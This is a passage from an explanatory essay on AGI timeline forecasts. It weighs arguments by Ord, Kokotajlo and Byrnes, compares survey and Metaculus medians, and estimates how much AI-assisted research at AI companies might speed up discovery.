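4. A step of that size would therefore take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

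Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training because developers had started with so little. If reinforcement learning costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, ten times more of it raises the total cost by about 9 per cent. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that developers may soon become unable to turn more computation into more intelligence. Longer answers would still help, but users would have to pay for the extra computation each time.

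This is a serious challenge to forecasts based on the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo similarly worried that the trend might return to its slower long-run pace as reinforcement learning came to dominate training costs. But Ord had to read the slopes from OpenAI graphs that had no numbers on one axis. His estimate also assumes a fixed training method, although a better method could achieve the same result with far less computation. In the year after he wrote, Epoch's index kept rising at about its usual rate. That does not yet refute him, since he later said in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion that he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

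### Kokotajlo's reasons for doubting the obstacles

Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about what current methods lack, because researchers have overcome one supposed limit after another over the past ten years. He makes exceptions for continual learning and learning from little data. He says progress on these may have covered only a small part of the distance to human level, but he also finds it plausible that both are only a few years away.

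He then questions whether AI needs either of them to speed up AI research. A company could collect experience from all the working copies of a model, which might make up for how slowly each copy learns. It could also update the model regularly, let it manage very large sets of files, and quickly build new training exercises for tasks it did badly. If this automated most AI research, he expects new paradigms to follow soon. On this view, a missing idea delays AGI only if AI needs it to become a good researcher.

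His own forecast covers a wide range of dates. In December 2025, he put the chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 at about 9 per cent, and the chance of there still being no AGI in 2050 at 6 per cent.

### A small step from obscurity

Steven Byrnes agrees with the sceptics that language models will never become AGI, whatever developers add to them. In a 2025 essay, he wrote that an AGI should be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human help. He still considers AGI a serious danger because he thinks a different kind of AI could arrive with very little warning.

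His evidence is the human brain. The genome has room for a learning method but not for much knowledge, and people differ little from chimpanzees in evolutionary terms. He infers that a fairly simple learning method, mainly in the brain's outer layer, the cortex, made farming, computing and spaceflight possible. Researchers have not yet worked out this method. Once they do, he expects it to surpass humans with little further work, because a system that learns as people do would pick up each new job without a team having to gather special data or build a training exercise for it. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run such a system at human level.

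Byrnes therefore expects the important work to come from people who test small, unimpressive models and publish results that few others notice. If he is right, forecasters can learn little about when AGI will arrive from counting recent successes or extending benchmark trends. His view also makes "scaling is not enough" a reason for worry rather than the comfort it usually is, because superhuman AI could arrive very soon after someone finds the last missing idea.

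Readers raised several objections:

- Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its method, so a failure of language models would be no reason to expect that discovery within ten years.
- Several rivals to the transformer perform about as well but no better, which suggests a limit they all share. Another reader answered that the limit could belong to the general approach.
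- The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card.

One reader pointed out that training a model with roughly the computation a brain performs in a lifetime now costs about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years, so many more groups will be able to try unusual ideas at that scale. The reader saw this as a reason to expect AGI sooner, but thought it would not on its own justify more than about a 25 per cent chance of AGI in ten years.

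Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely improve through one sudden breakthrough that people could have made much earlier. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Only the chain reaction depended on new scientific understanding, which he thinks AGI also needs. His argument supports the possibility of a sudden arrival but gives no date for the discovery.

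### Current forecasts and what they define

In a survey of AI researchers published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method, not a date, so a respondent could agree with the majority and still expect the next idea within five years. The result is nevertheless sometimes quoted as evidence that AGI is far off. The survey also predates most of the progress described in earlier sections.

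The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, about AGI timelines. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute also asked for the median year if that happened. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of general AI.

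| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak version | July 2026 | One system that passes a set of tests, including a Turing test, school maths and a video game | August 2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | December 2025 | AI that can replace an AGI project's entire coding staff | Mid-2032 |
| Metaculus, strong version | July 2026 | One system that passes a long Turing test and hard exams, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
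| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Much of the range in AGI forecasts comes from differences in the milestones being forecast. An AI that passes a fixed set of tests need not be better than nearly every lawyer, accountant and engineer. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Yet a machine that could do every task better should be able to do every job.

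The expert panel's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The panel puts the chance of that at 80 per cent, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent rather than 50. However, the institute itself says in a 2026 report on the future of AI research that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

People also confuse the most likely year with the median, so AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports both. In the worked example, the second discovery is most likely to come around year five, but its median date is 8.4 years away and the average is ten. A forecaster who gives five years as the most likely date may therefore expect to wait longer. Uncertainty about missing ideas also stretches the late end of a forecast far more than the early end. Lifland's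 middle 80 per cent runs from 2027 to 2085.

These forecasts have changed quickly, sometimes for reasons other than new evidence about AI. The group's new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than its April 2025 model did. About two years of that shift came about because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would help in the meantime. The old model wrongly assumed that software research would not get harder as it progressed, and an error in the model exaggerated the early speed-up. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, close to the faster pace that Kokotajlo had considered.

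### Whether AI can find the ideas

In the worked example, even someone convinced that two ideas are missing should expect AGI within ten years if AI triples the rate of discovery. AI companies have started to publish figures relevant to this speed-up, though none measures the rate of discovery directly.

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, and the company has an interest in the result.

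Suppose the 26 per cent corresponds to the same share of the time that research used to take, and that Claude does this work instantly. If everything else takes as long as before, research goes about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). To triple the pace in the same way, AI would have to do two thirds of the work. This estimate is crude, because AI also lets researchers try experiments they would otherwise have skipped. But it shows why AI can write most of a company's code without multiplying its discoveries.

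OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. The system carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a paper covered by Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026), more than 20 researchers say that some tentative extrapolations point to the automation of months-long research projects by mid-2028.

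These figures are mainly about carrying out research. AI Futures Project treats research taste as a separate skill because faster coding soon stops helping when a company can't afford more experiments. In its median case with Lifland's parameters, improvements in taste alone would not set off accelerating progress, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 per cent longer than the last. In 38 per cent of its simulations, each doubling took less time than the last. The two NeurIPS projects described earlier, in which agents did all the engineering but produced work that the original researchers rejected, suggest that taste was still the weaker skill in mid-2026.

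There is reason to expect AI to get better at AI research, because reinforcement learning works well where results are easy to check, and many ideas about AI are easier to check than business plans or theories of history. An agent can change a network's design, train a small version and measure the loss within hours. If Alexander is right that useful proposals already exist, testing thousands of them may be enough, without a flash of insight. Some ideas are much harder to test this way. A method for continual learning has to be tested over months of varied work, and an idea that fails in a small model might succeed in a large one, just as Google's larger PaLM succeeded at comparing word senses where GPT-3 had failed.

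Byrnes doubts that language models will do more than help researchers the way search engines and programming libraries have. He may be right if the next paradigm depends on a concept that current models can't form. But a system can find something by trial and error without having a concept of it. Evolution produced human learning that way, though it took hundreds of millions of years.

A change in the rate of major discoveries would be hard to detect quickly. If they come once every five years on average, there is a 33 per cent chance of at least one in any two-year period. If AI tripled that rate, the chance would rise to 70 per cent, which still leaves a 30 per cent chance of two years without a major discovery.
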